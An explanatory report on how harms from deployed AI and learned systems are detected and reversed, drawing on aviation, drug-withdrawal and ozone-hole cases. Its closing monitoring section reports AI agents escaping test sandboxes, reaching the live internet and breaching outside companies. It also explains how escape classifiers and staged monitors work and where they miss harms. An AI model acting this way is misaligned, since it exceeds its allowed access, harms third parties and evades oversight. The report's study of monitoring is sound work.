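# How harm from learned systems is detected and reversed: monitoring, disclosure, investigation and rollback

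## The steps between a harm and its correction

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data. Engineers choose the form of a model, and a training procedure adjusts its many numerical parameters until the outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes out the rules the finished system follows. Fraud scores, recommenders, chatbots and AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks using other software) are all learned systems. The organisation that trains a model is its developer, and the organisation that uses it on people or tasks is its deployer. One company can be both, but a bank or a ministry often rents a model that someone else trained and still controls.

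Some learned systems harm people, and tests before release cannot catch every case. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) points out that a model may perform differently in a new setting or when connected to a tool such as a web browser, and that nobody can anticipate every effect of two AI systems interacting. A good deal therefore depends on correction after release, which requires people to notice the harm, find its cause, change or withdraw the system, and remedy the damage.

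### Why the harm is hard to see

Suppose a benefits office uses a model to score the fraud risk of each claim from 0 to 100, and staff stop the payment when the score exceeds 80. If inspectors mostly visited one district in the years covered by the training data, most of the recorded fraud would come from there, and the model could learn to give that district high scores. A reviewer could not trace the problem to a line of code, as in conventional software, because it results from the combined effect of the model's parameters. The claimant sees only their own refusal, and the caseworker sees only a score. Detecting the unfairness requires comparing many claims and knowing which were honest. Dutch parents whom the tax authority wrongly pursued over childcare benefits spent years fighting their cases one at a time.

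Scale makes this worse with a chatbot, because a fault in its parameters reaches everyone who asks a similar question, while a bad human adviser harms only his own clients. This happened when OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o made the chatbot flatter its users. Someone who reads a single conversation may still find nothing wrong with it. *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution* (Skumanich and Kim, 2026) gives the mild example of a writing assistant that several teams in one organisation use. Each team finds its texts helpful, and only a person who looks across the teams sees the same narrative structure recurring in unrelated work. The example is an illustration, not a measured case, but the benefits office has the same problem with higher stakes.

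The system now running may also differ from the one the deployer tested. Providers of rented models can change them without renaming them, and the deployer has no part in the decision. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, where the provider keeps the model but alters its safety filters, settings or infrastructure, from product drift, where the provider replaces or removes the model.

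In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine model providers on what outsiders can learn about changes to their models. Seven published numerical safety results, but none offered a way to verify that the model answering a customer is the one that produced those results. Eight kept public release notes, but only two flagged changes relevant to safety. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept one model name in service for nineteen months, during which the underlying model went through ten documented releases. Customers could have learned of those changes from the release notes but not from the model name. The study covers public documents and standard access, so it cannot show how often a change did harm.

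*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites an earlier measurement in which the share of GPT-4's code answers that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, with no change of version. The measure is strict, since stray formatting can stop a correct program from running, but a customer's software would still have broken. Alarms that count failed requests miss such a change because the service still returns answers. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) puts the time to detect this kind of failure at anywhere from a day to weeks.

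### What correction needs

Six steps have to happen between the first harm and its repair. Each requires different information, and the people who have it are often not the ones who need it.

| Step | Information needed | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The system leaves a trace | Input, output, time and model version for each decision | The deployer, and the company that hosts the model |
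| Someone notices | Complaints, later outcomes, shifts in the pattern of outputs | Affected people and the deployer |
| Someone ties the harm to the system | Traces joined to outcomes, with comparable cases | Nobody holds all of it |
| Someone with authority decides | Size of the harm, cost of stopping, available alternatives | Managers at the deployer or developer, sometimes a regulator |
| Engineers change the system | An earlier version, its settings, a test for the fault | The developer |
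| The deployer repairs the damage | Who suffered harm, and what each person lost | The deployer's files and the affected people |

Earlier schemes divide the work differently. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the companies that build the most capable models, has four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery with follow-up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening. The trace and the repair should be separate steps because either can fail while every other step works. For example, an office can promptly switch off a faulty score and still have no list of the people refused because of it.

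Tying a harm to a system is usually the hardest of the six steps in practice. In the benefits office, claimants know that they were honest, the office knows their scores, and the vendor knows which version of the model ran that week, but none of them can establish the cause alone. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, in *Governments Need to Increase and Interconnect Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, therefore want governments to link three kinds of data: where organisations have built a model into their services, how people use those services, and what incidents and effects follow. According to Stein and Dunlop in 2024, governments had no general power to obtain such data, and AI companies reported incidents only through voluntary programmes. They also took seriously the objection that a state that scans people's conversations with chatbots limits their political freedom.

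Affected people can report harm without any of this access. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes software that sorts large numbers of public social media posts about AI to flag possible new kinds of harm, for use alongside interviews and community audits. How soon a harm is detected then depends on when people post, which may be long before a formal study appears. The method suits chatbots better than risk scores, because a claimant who does not know that a model scored her claim is unlikely to post about the model.

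People can also notice something odd without knowing that it matters. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from AI agents under test in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. It therefore makes sense to define the detection delay as the time from the first harm until someone able to act knows of it. Under this definition, the delay continues if an engineer sees unusual activity in a log but does not recognise the harm.

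The steps do not have to happen in order. A deployer can suspend a system at a warning sign and look for the explanation afterwards, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that automatic limits can act before anyone understands the problem. Suspension stops new harm at the source but does not undo what people and other systems have already done with the outputs. *AI Debris* (2026) similarly argues that current governance frameworks mostly treat shutdown as a technical process and overlook what remains in the institution after a system is gone.

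### How delay turns into harm

A simple model connects the steps to the size of the damage:

**harm before correction = harm per day × (days to detect + days to decide + days to reverse) + harm that nobody can undo**

Engineers who run large online services reason in much the same way. In *Are your SLOs realistic?*, a Google guide, Sachto (2022) counts the time users are unhappy as the time to detect a failure plus the time to repair it, and also accounts for how often failures occur and what share of users they affect. Restoring an online service mostly ends the harm, but correcting a benefits score still leaves the claimants already refused without their money, which is why the last term above is needed.

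The numbers in this example are invented. The office processes 2,000 claims a day, which is its exposure, the number of decisions in which the harm could occur. The faulty score wrongly stops 2% of them, or 40 a day. Managers learn of the problem after 200 days, take another 40 to investigate and decide, and need 10 more to restore the previous scoring method. The fault therefore runs for 250 days and causes 10,000 wrongful refusals. Meanwhile, other agencies copied the office's fraud flags into records that nobody can now trace, and those copies cause another 600, bringing the total to 10,600.

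| Change (invented numbers) | Days the fault runs | Wrongful refusals | Refusals avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 10,600 | – |
| Halve detection, to 100 days | 150 | 6,600 | 4,000 |
| Halve the decision, to 20 days | 230 | 9,800 | 800 |
| Halve the reversal, to 5 days | 245 | 10,400 | 200 |

Each day cut from any of the delays avoids 40 refusals. Detection is the best delay to shorten here because it has the most days that could be removed, unless those days are much harder to remove than the others. A rule that suspends the score within two days of a serious warning would also help, avoiding 1,520 refusals with little effort. But if the office had discarded its previous method and needed 300 days to build a replacement, the total would have been 22,200 refusals. Keeping the old method ready would then have been the most effective measure, avoiding 11,600 of them.

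The model makes two simplifications, and correcting either one strengthens the case for acting early. First, it holds the harm per day constant, but a deployer can introduce a system gradually. If a tenth of the claims went through the new score at first, the daily harm would be 4. Sachto recommends gradual release for this reason, and recommends rollback, meaning a return to an earlier version, because it usually helps users much faster than building a corrected one. Second, the model treats the irreversible part of the harm as fixed, but that part tends to grow with time. If the copied flags always add 6% to the refusals, halving the detection time also lowers the irreversible part from 600 to 360.

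### Collingridge's dilemma of control

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) gives the best-known account of why it is hard to act early against a technology's harms. Collingridge argued that people can avoid these harms only if they know that the harms exist or are coming and are able to change the technology. The two conditions seldom hold together. A new technology is easy to change, but too little is known about its effects to justify changing it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to alter, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today everyone can see these effects, but change is hard.

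Collingridge called the cause entrenchment. Other technologies adjust to the new one, so changing it means changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks* emphasises the groups of people that gather around a technology, acquire an interest in keeping it and obstruct control. With a learned system, the entrenchment is in what surrounds the model, since engineers can replace the model itself far more quickly than a city can rebuild its roads. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, lists what a public service may face if it leaves a cloud provider: rewriting applications for another interface, moving large datasets, replacing the identity and monitoring services, rebuilding the models it had adapted, and retraining staff.

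*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), which applies Collingridge's dilemma to AI, notes that he did not think it insurmountable. He considered early prediction hopeless and looked instead for decisions that stay correctable. He called a decision highly corrigible when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does little harm, which they can undo quickly and at little expense. This definition uses the same quantities as the delay model and adds the expense of shortening the delays.

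Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, set out the criteria that follow from this:

- Keep options open, so that nobody depends on a single technology.
- Prefer systems that are insensitive to error, where a wrong choice makes little difference to the final result because people can find and remedy it soon.
- Prefer systems that are easy to control, with a low "control cost", his term for the cost of applying a remedy. Where that cost is unknown, choose the option with low fixed costs, since less money is lost if the choice proves wrong.
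- Be wary of long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure. Collingridge found these in nuclear power and the US space shuttle, among other cases.

Monitoring and flexibility cost money, as Collingridge admitted, and Croy bases his objection on this. How much to spend on them depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which Collingridge says nobody can know early on. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of a programme to monitor air pollution. Croy concludes that most technologies lie somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, and that developers should include some correctable options among those they pursue without requiring every option to be correctable.

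This criticism of the general rule seems right, but it has less force against the cheaper precautions. An office that introduces a fraud score can learn from the record of earlier scores, and it doesn't need to forecast every possible fault to see the value of logging its decisions and keeping the previous method in working order. A new kind of AI agent has little history behind it, so how much to spend on precautions remains an open question. Genus and Stirling raise a different problem, that Collingridge never explained how to determine who counts as affected or how those people could gain real influence over the decision.

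### Seeing a fault and being able to change it

To make learned systems less opaque, companies publish test results, agencies explain their scores, and auditors ask to see the code. In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford (2018) describe ten limits of transparency. The first is that it can be disconnected from power, so publicity changes nothing if no institution is ready to use the information, or if those responsible can tolerate the embarrassment. Their example is the data broker industry, which has so far withstood calls for openness. They add that people can see inside a system without understanding it. Engineers with full access to Google's photo software could not say precisely why it had labelled Black people as gorillas. Published code may also be out of date, because the system can change after the code is released.

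In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that both transparency and individual explanations make citizens dependent, in problematic ways, on the experts and officials who run the systems, although advocates promise that these measures will empower the individual.

Tran names two conditions that must accompany disclosure if it is to lead to correction. "Authoritative corrigibility" means that evidence can reach a body with the power to require a response and carry out a correction. "Retained option value" means that a workable alternative still exists, technically, contractually and within the organisation. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a similar distinction for written records of decisions. When a record exists, someone has to answer for the decision, but there is accountability only if the answer can lead to correction or some other consequence. In their account of the leading AI companies,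 the abilities needed for correction are divided between organisations. The companies build the systems and make the decisions, while independent evaluators can examine and warn but cannot stop anything.

Suppose an auditor publishes proof of the district bias in the benefits office. If only the vendor can alter the model, and the office has no contractual right to demand a change, the office may go on refusing honest claims even after it learns of the fault. If the office is free to suspend the score but has dismissed the staff who assessed claims by hand, suspension would delay everyone's payments, and managers will put it off. If the office has both the authority to act and another working way to assess claims, the same audit could lead it to end the wrongful refusals within days.

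Providers of rented models can supply part of that fallback. Abraham and Bucknall found that the hosting company Replicate identifies each version of a model by a code computed from its contents and keeps older versions available, so customers can confirm which version they tested and use it again. No other company in their sample offered an equivalent.

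## How aviation, medicine and other fields found and undid harm

Airlines, drug regulators and atmospheric scientists had to find and reverse harms long before anyone deployed a learned system, and they left dated records of who noticed, who hesitated and what changed. None of these harms came from a model fitted to data, and even the Boeing 737 MAX's flight software followed rules that engineers had written. The cases are useful because they show how institutions behave, including well-funded ones that had the evidence and did not act on it.

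### Near-miss reports in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain after a misunderstanding between the pilots and air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the controllers in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to NASA (2021), the United pilots told their company, but there was no mechanism for warning other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, also had the information at the time, according to NASA (2017).

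The FAA first tried to collect such warnings itself. *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), an FAA circular to pilots and controllers, acknowledged that many incidents might go unreported because the people involved feared punishment. It promised to waive disciplinary action if someone reported a violation within five days, except in cases such as accidents, crimes and gross negligence. Pilots still had to send their reports to the agency that could suspend their licences, and had to ask in writing for anonymity. In August 1975 the FAA agreed to let NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, receive the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on that basis in April 1976.

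The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how the system works now. NASA staff first screen each report. They pass reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the accident investigators and the FAA, with the names attached. For every other report, they send back the strip with the reporter's name as a receipt, without keeping a copy of it, and delete anything else that could identify the people involved. They pass urgent hazards to the FAA only after removing this information, and the FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone.

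If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, the pilot can show the receipt as proof of having reported it. The FAA may then record a violation but imposes no fine or suspension. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence. The pilot must also have sent the report within ten days, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

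People who report a near miss can get immunity from penalties because the person who knows most about it is often the one who made the mistake. Punishing that person corrects one pilot at most, while a report can warn everyone who flies the same approach. James Dow, then the FAA's deputy administrator, fought what AOPA, the US aircraft owners' and pilots' association, calls a "significant bureaucratic battle" to make the immunity strong enough for people to talk. Some careless pilots escape a penalty as a result, so the conditions limit immunity to honest mistakes by people without a recent record.

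By July 2016 the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) had received over 1.3 million reports, according to NASA (2016). That figure shows that people trust the system enough to use it, but it doesn't measure how many accidents the system prevented. The reports also cannot show how common a hazard is, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported. For this reason, the ASRS entry in SKYbrary, an aviation safety encyclopedia, advises caution with any statistic based on the reports alone.

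### Investigators who do not run the system

When an aircraft crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. Congress made it independent of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and charged it with establishing the facts and the probable cause. It recommends changes, and the FAA decides whether to make them. The NTSB's independence matters because the FAA's own decisions are sometimes among the causes.

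On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Homendy (2026) described the National Transportation Safety Board's findings to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. A helicopter flying at the highest recommended altitude along the east bank of the Potomac had only about 75 feet of vertical separation from an airliner landing on runway 33. FAA data from January 2018 to February 2025 contained 4,067 encounters near the airport in which a helicopter and an aeroplane came within 1,000 feet of each other, and 348 within 500 feet. FAA rules required a yearly review of the helicopter routes, but the agency could produce no evidence that anyone had carried one out.

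The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* faults the FAA for not acting on recommendations from local controllers and helicopter operators. According to the Washington Examiner, the board heard that air traffic staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility look bad. A national promise of confidentiality had existed for almost fifty years by then, but it evidently did not remove the pressure not to report inside one workplace, and it could not ensure that anyone analysed the data the FAA already had.

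The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the collision. The board issued two urgent recommendations on 11 March, and three days later the FAA removed the dangerous stretch of the route from its charts. The board's full report took until February 2026. Urgent recommendations let investigators call a hazard intolerable before they have established everything that contributed to it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

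The two 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when a regulator must decide what to do about a known hazard before the investigation ends. The aircraft had flight software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed in Indonesia. Indonesian investigators led the inquiry. Their preliminary report of 27 November contained no analysis (U.S. House of Representatives, 2019), and the final report took a year.

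The FAA acted sooner than that, but mildly. On 7 November, according to FlightGlobal, it issued a directive cautioning pilots to review existing procedures for an unwanted nose-down movement. The directive did not mention MCAS, as Aerospace America later pointed out, and Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manual. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the FAA had already concluded by then that Boeing would have to change the design.

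On 3 December FAA staff estimated the risk if pilots followed the directive but MCAS was left unchanged. They projected more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the expected 30-year service life of a fleet then forecast to reach 4,800 aircraft. They assumed that only one pilot in a hundred would fail to respond properly when MCAS misfired.

When the FAA let the fleet keep flying, it expected a corrected version of MCAS by July 2019, so its decision depended on the risk over the next seven months. A rough calculation shows how small that risk could look. Fifteen crashes over 30 years in a fleet of 4,800 aircraft is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. The 387 aircraft in service by March 2019 would together fly about 226 aircraft-years in seven months, giving a chance of about 1 in 40 that another would crash before the correction arrived. But that estimate depended mostly on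 the assumption about how often pilots would fail to respond. If one in ten failed, the chance would have been about 1 in 5.

Boeing had evidence against that assumption. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS misfire and described the result as catastrophic. FAA guidance expects pilots to react to this type of fault within four seconds. Boeing noted the event in at least six internal documents, but the House Transportation Committee found no record that it ever told the FAA, which was therefore estimating the risk without this result.

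Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told committee staff that pilots are part of the system and that the FAA relies on them to do certain things. In February 2019 he described the first crash to members of Congress as a one-off. That month an FAA office also drafted a review of how Boeing had certified MCAS. It found no violation of the rules, which was better evidence that the rules were inadequate than that the aircraft was safe. Meanwhile Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft in the five months after the first crash, exposing more people to a fault that both Boeing and the FAA knew about.

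Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, bringing the deaths in the two accidents to 346. By 12 March authorities in China, Britain, Germany and several other countries had grounded the aircraft because the two crashes looked alike. That evening the FAA still refused to do so, saying it saw no basis in its data for a grounding. The next morning Boeing showed officials that the two flight paths matched, and reported that a part found at the crash site was in the position in which MCAS could operate. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon. The FAA, its critics and the foreign regulators largely agreed about the facts of the second crash but disagreed about who had to prove what. The FAA wanted evidence that the aircraft was unsafe, while the others wanted evidence that it was safe.

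The public did not see the risk estimate until the House committee released it in December 2019. A later review by the US National Academy of Sciences made 13 recommendations and criticised how little of the FAA's method was visible to the public, according to Flying. If the estimate had been published earlier, test pilots or foreign regulators might have challenged the one-in-a-hundred figure while the fleet was still flying.

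### Medicines and the reports that never arrive

Drug regulators rely heavily on spontaneous reports from doctors, pharmacists and patients who suspect that a medicine caused a reaction. The reports go to the national authority, directly or through the manufacturer, and reviewers look for patterns in them, partly with statistical tests. The authority can then add a warning, tell doctors not to prescribe the drug to certain patients, or withdraw it.

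Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and put the median share of adverse drug reactions that go unreported at 94%. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) lists the reasons that earlier research found among health workers: not knowing how to report, conflicts of interest, forgetfulness, lack of time, and doubt about whether the drug was responsible. Fear of punishment, which the aviation system tried to address, is not prominent on that list. Protection from penalties would do little to increase reporting by doctors who have not connected a patient's symptom with a drug.

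Onakpoya and colleagues studied medicines withdrawn between 1953 and 2013 and recorded the dates of each medicine's launch, the first published report of the relevant reaction, and the first withdrawal anywhere.

| Median interval, in years | All 462 medicines | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 | 4 |
| First reported reaction to first withdrawal | 6 | 3 |
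| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 | 10 |

Reports came sooner for newer drugs, but among drugs launched after 1960, the interval between report and withdrawal did not consistently shorten. The study suggests that regulators struggled to establish causes and enforced their decisions inconsistently. Some of the apparent improvement is probably an artefact, because a drug launched in 2000 could enter the study only if it was withdrawn within about 13 years, while one launched in 1950 could be included even if its withdrawal took six decades.

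The study leaves out harmful drugs that are still on sale and the time between the first patient's reaction and the first published report. The delay from first harm to correction is therefore longer than the table shows, though nobody knows by how much.

Case reports were the best available evidence for 71% of the withdrawals, so regulators often acted without a formal study. But they seldom acted together, and withdrew only 43 of the 462 medicines worldwide and 179 in only one country each. Regulators were least likely to withdraw a drug in Africa, where many countries lacked the capacity to monitor medicines, so patients there could still be given drugs that other countries had withdrawn.

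Case reports were badly suited to revealing that rofecoxib, a painkiller Merck sold as Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attack. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to blame a painkiller. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug in May 1999. In November 2000, a trial reported heart attacks in 0.4% of patients taking it, against 0.1% of those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the comparison group, and since no group had taken a placebo, the trial alone could not show whether this was true. The drug's label included the finding from April 2002. In September 2004, a second trial, which had a placebo group, found roughly twice the risk of heart attack and stroke among patients taking rofecoxib, and Merck withdrew the drug the same month.

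Nearly four years passed between the first trial's publication and the withdrawal. Merck could stop sales at once, but it could not reverse the harm rofecoxib had already done. David Graham, a scientist at the drug agency, and his colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

### The ozone hole and the satellite that saw it

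The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light from the sun. By the early 1980s scientists expected chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, to thin it by about 1% a decade. In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported a far larger loss. Ozone above their Halley station was falling steeply each spring, and in October 1983 it had dropped below 200 Dobson units, the standard measure of how much ozone lies overhead.

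A NASA satellite had been measuring ozone over the same region since 1978. According to the popular explanation, NASA did not announce the hole first because its computers threw the evidence away. *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a school text from the Lawrence Hall of Science, says that NASA scientists programmed the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range and found the low values only after Farman's paper. NASA's own Earth Observatory website gives much the same account in *Research Satellites for Atmospheric Sciences, 1978-Present*.

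The scientists who processed the data give a different account. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim asked NASA about the story and printed the reply in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). Richard McPeters, head of the ozone processing team, explained that the software marked readings below 180 units as possibly wrong but never deleted them. In the summer of 1984, while processing the data for October 1983, his team noticed a sudden rise in marked readings. McPeters traced the myth to a colleague who had answered a question on a television programme but had not worked on the data.

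The team's next check delayed them. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) describes how they compared the satellite readings with those from the ground station at the South Pole, which had a good reputation. The station reported normal ozone, around 300 units, but its readings were wrong because someone had taken them at the wrong wavelengths. Its scientists later retracted them. Halley's correct readings would have settled the question, but the British did not send them to the international archive. New South Pole data in October 1984 agreed with the satellite, and in December the team submitted a summary to a conference that would not meet until August 1985.

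An earlier chance came in October 1983, when Shanklin wrote to a NASA centre in Virginia to ask whether satellites could confirm the low values at Halley. Staff there forwarded the letter to a colleague, but no record shows that it reached the satellite team in Maryland. Even if it had, the team could not have answered at once, because its processing ran about nine months behind the measurements.

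Farman remained unconvinced. In an interview quoted beneath Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know?* (2017), he said that the software had been flagging about 70% of the October data without anyone looking, and that NASA knew of the problem from about January 1985. The conference summary of December 1984 contradicts him on the date. He was right that flags are of little use unless someone counts them promptly, and nine months was too slow. Schmidt, a NASA climate scientist who used to repeat the popular version himself, concludes that poor communication between separate groups did more damage than faith in an algorithm. The documents support him. The filter worked, but a backlog and a wrong reference measurement delayed the people reading its output by most of a year.

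The ozone hole influenced the political response less directly than is usually claimed. Plans to phase out CFCs predated its discovery, and Bhartia and McPeters doubt that it directly influenced the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out production, though it helped the public and governments to accept the treaty. Scientists were still debating the hole's cause in 1985, and the research flights that identified chlorine as the cause took place in 1987, the same year as the treaty. Stopping production did not close the hole, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. More than thirty years after the treaty, NASA Earth Observatory (2020) reported that scientists had begun to see definitive proof of recovery.

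### What carries over to learned systems

In each of these cases the people who could act had a warning, or the data for one, long before they acted.

| Case | Warning or data available | Decision that stopped new harm at the source | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington helicopter route | Close encounters recorded from January 2018 | Route removed, March 2025 | About 7 years |
| 737 MAX | Risk estimate, 3 December 2018 | US grounding, 13 March 2019 | 100 days |
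| Rofecoxib | First trial published, November 2000 | Withdrawal, September 2004 | 46 months |
| Ozone layer | Halley results published, May 1985 | Treaty agreed, September 1987 | 28 months |

In the cases in the table, deciding what to do about a fault often took longer than finding it, unlike in the invented benefits office. This suggests that better detection alone will not correct much. But these are famous cases, and a harm that nobody notices has no timeline to include, so the table cannot show that detection is the easier part.

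Where correction worked, people could measure the harm, had a duty or a safe way to report it, could call on investigators who did not run the system, and had an alternative to it. Learned systems meet these conditions unevenly.

A plane crash is obvious, and ozone can be measured in a standard unit and compared with a long record, but a wrongful refusal of benefits looks like a correct one until somebody re-examines the claim. Rofecoxib is a closer parallel. It increased the number of heart attacks, which also occur without the drug, so the excess was visible only against a comparison group. A benefits office can make a similar comparison for a learned system by sending a random share of claims through its old procedure, at far less cost than a drug trial.

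Exposure, the number of flights or conversations in which harm could have occurred, is harder to measure. The NTSB could count close encounters over seven years because radar records the flights near an airport whether or not anyone reports a problem. The equivalent for a chatbot is its conversation logs, which the company holds. An outsider who collects a hundred complaints cannot tell whether they came from a thousand conversations or a billion. The pilots' reports have the same limit.

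Frequent version changes make the problem worse. Rofecoxib tablets from 1999 and 2003 contained the same drug, so regulators could combine evidence from both years. Regulators typically took three years to withdraw a newer drug after the first report on it. In that time, a model that changed as often as DeepSeek's would go through about 19 releases, and regulators would be judging a version that the company no longer offers. Reports about learned systems therefore need to record the exact version, and decisions need to come within weeks, probably as temporary suspensions, which Onakpoya and colleagues also recommend considering for medicines.

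*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends a reporting system for harms from AI, on the grounds that even perfectly designed policies cannot prevent every one. It adds that existing regulators could act on many of the reports without new powers. Some jurisdictions have since made certain reports compulsory. Copying aviation's protection for people who report would take more care, because it forgives an individual's honest mistake, while a fault in a model often follows from a company's decision about what to test or when to release. Waiving the company's penalties would weaken its reason to prevent the harm, so the protection should go to the engineers and caseworkers who report. Anonymity will also be harder to keep than in aviation, where thousands of pilots fly similar routes. Few companies train the most capable models, so a useful description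 of an incident may identify the company and even the team.

Independent investigators need records that the operator did not select for them. In the Washington collision, the controller told the helicopter crew that the airliner was "circling" to another runway. Homendy explained that the helicopter's cockpit recorder showed the crew never received that word. An investigator with only the tower's recording would have concluded that the crew knew. AI agents raise the same difficulty, because the deployer's software may add to or cut a user's instruction before the model receives it. An investigation needs records of both what the user typed and what the model received. It also needs the version of the model that was running, which the provider may since have retired.

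Learned systems seem to compare best with these other fields in how quickly a fallback is available. Airlines had other aircraft, patients had other painkillers, and industry developed replacements for CFCs, but a developer that keeps its earlier checkpoints can often return to one far sooner than any of these substitutes could arrive. Waiting for a corrected version is riskier. In November 2018 a Boeing official told pilots that the MCAS correction might take about six weeks, and in September 2020 the fleet was still grounded. If the FAA had made continued flying conditional on that first date, the deadline would have passed about two months before the second crash.

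A fault in a widely used model can affect all its users on the day of release. Harm from MCAS and rofecoxib spread more slowly, because MCAS, though installed on every 737 MAX, needed a faulty sensor to do harm, and rofecoxib reached patients one prescription at a time. In 2012, faulty software (not a learned system) lost the trading firm Knight Capital over $400 million in about 45 minutes. A company with central control of its software can also correct every copy together, as Waymo has done with its robotaxis. A developer that publishes open weights gives up that control. It can stop offering the file, but the copies already downloaded stay in use, much as the CFCs already in the air went on destroying ozone after the 1987 Montreal Protocol.

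## Monitoring by the organisation that runs the system

Central control of a model is useful only once someone knows that something is wrong. The company that runs the system is usually best placed to find out early, because it holds the logs. Post-deployment monitoring means measuring a system's behaviour and effects once it is in use.

In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines the discussions with a review of 87 papers and sorts what organisations monitor into six categories. The last column gives examples from the invented benefits office.

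| Category | Question | What the benefits office could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of stopped claims that inspectors confirm as fraud |
| Operational | Does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure? | Failed requests and response times |
| Human factors | Are the outputs good, and can people understand the system? | How often caseworkers overrule the score |
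| Security | Is the system safe from attack and misuse? | Attempts to tamper with claim records |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and directives? | Whether each refusal letter gives the reasons the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Debt and evictions among people refused |

An organisation can monitor its system constantly and still collect no data on the harm it is doing. The office can read response times within seconds, but evictions appear months later in another agency's files, and someone has to think of looking there. Workshop participants warned of this "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are easy to get. Rao and colleagues found that organisations had not yet widely adopted measures of human flourishing, and that participants were often unsure what to monitor at all.

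### From real-time filters to later outcomes

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes three automated layers that AI providers use: filters that act immediately, slower checks on what the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs. User reports and data on later outcomes add information from outside the system. The faster layers can prevent harm, but they work with less time and evidence.

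Real-time filters are usually small classifiers that read a user's request and the model's output and block whatever appears to break a rule. After its models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic built such a filter to watch its test environments. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that when the classifier detects an attempt to escape, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Such filters suit harms that someone can recognise in a single exchange, such as a request for malware. They would not reveal that a fraud-scoring system leads to too many refusals in one district, because no single refusal breaks a rule.

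Slower review can take in more context. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI first uses probes to look for patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the whole transcript before deciding whether to call a person. In September 2026, a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. The monitoring system flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and a human responder began work three minutes later.

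OpenAI also tested the new system by replaying the records of an earlier incident, in which its agents had broken into the AI hosting company Hugging Face. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated test environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A replay is an easier test than a new incident, since the engineers already knew what had gone wrong. Staged review also can't catch a harm that the less thorough first check misses, because the careful reviewers never see it.

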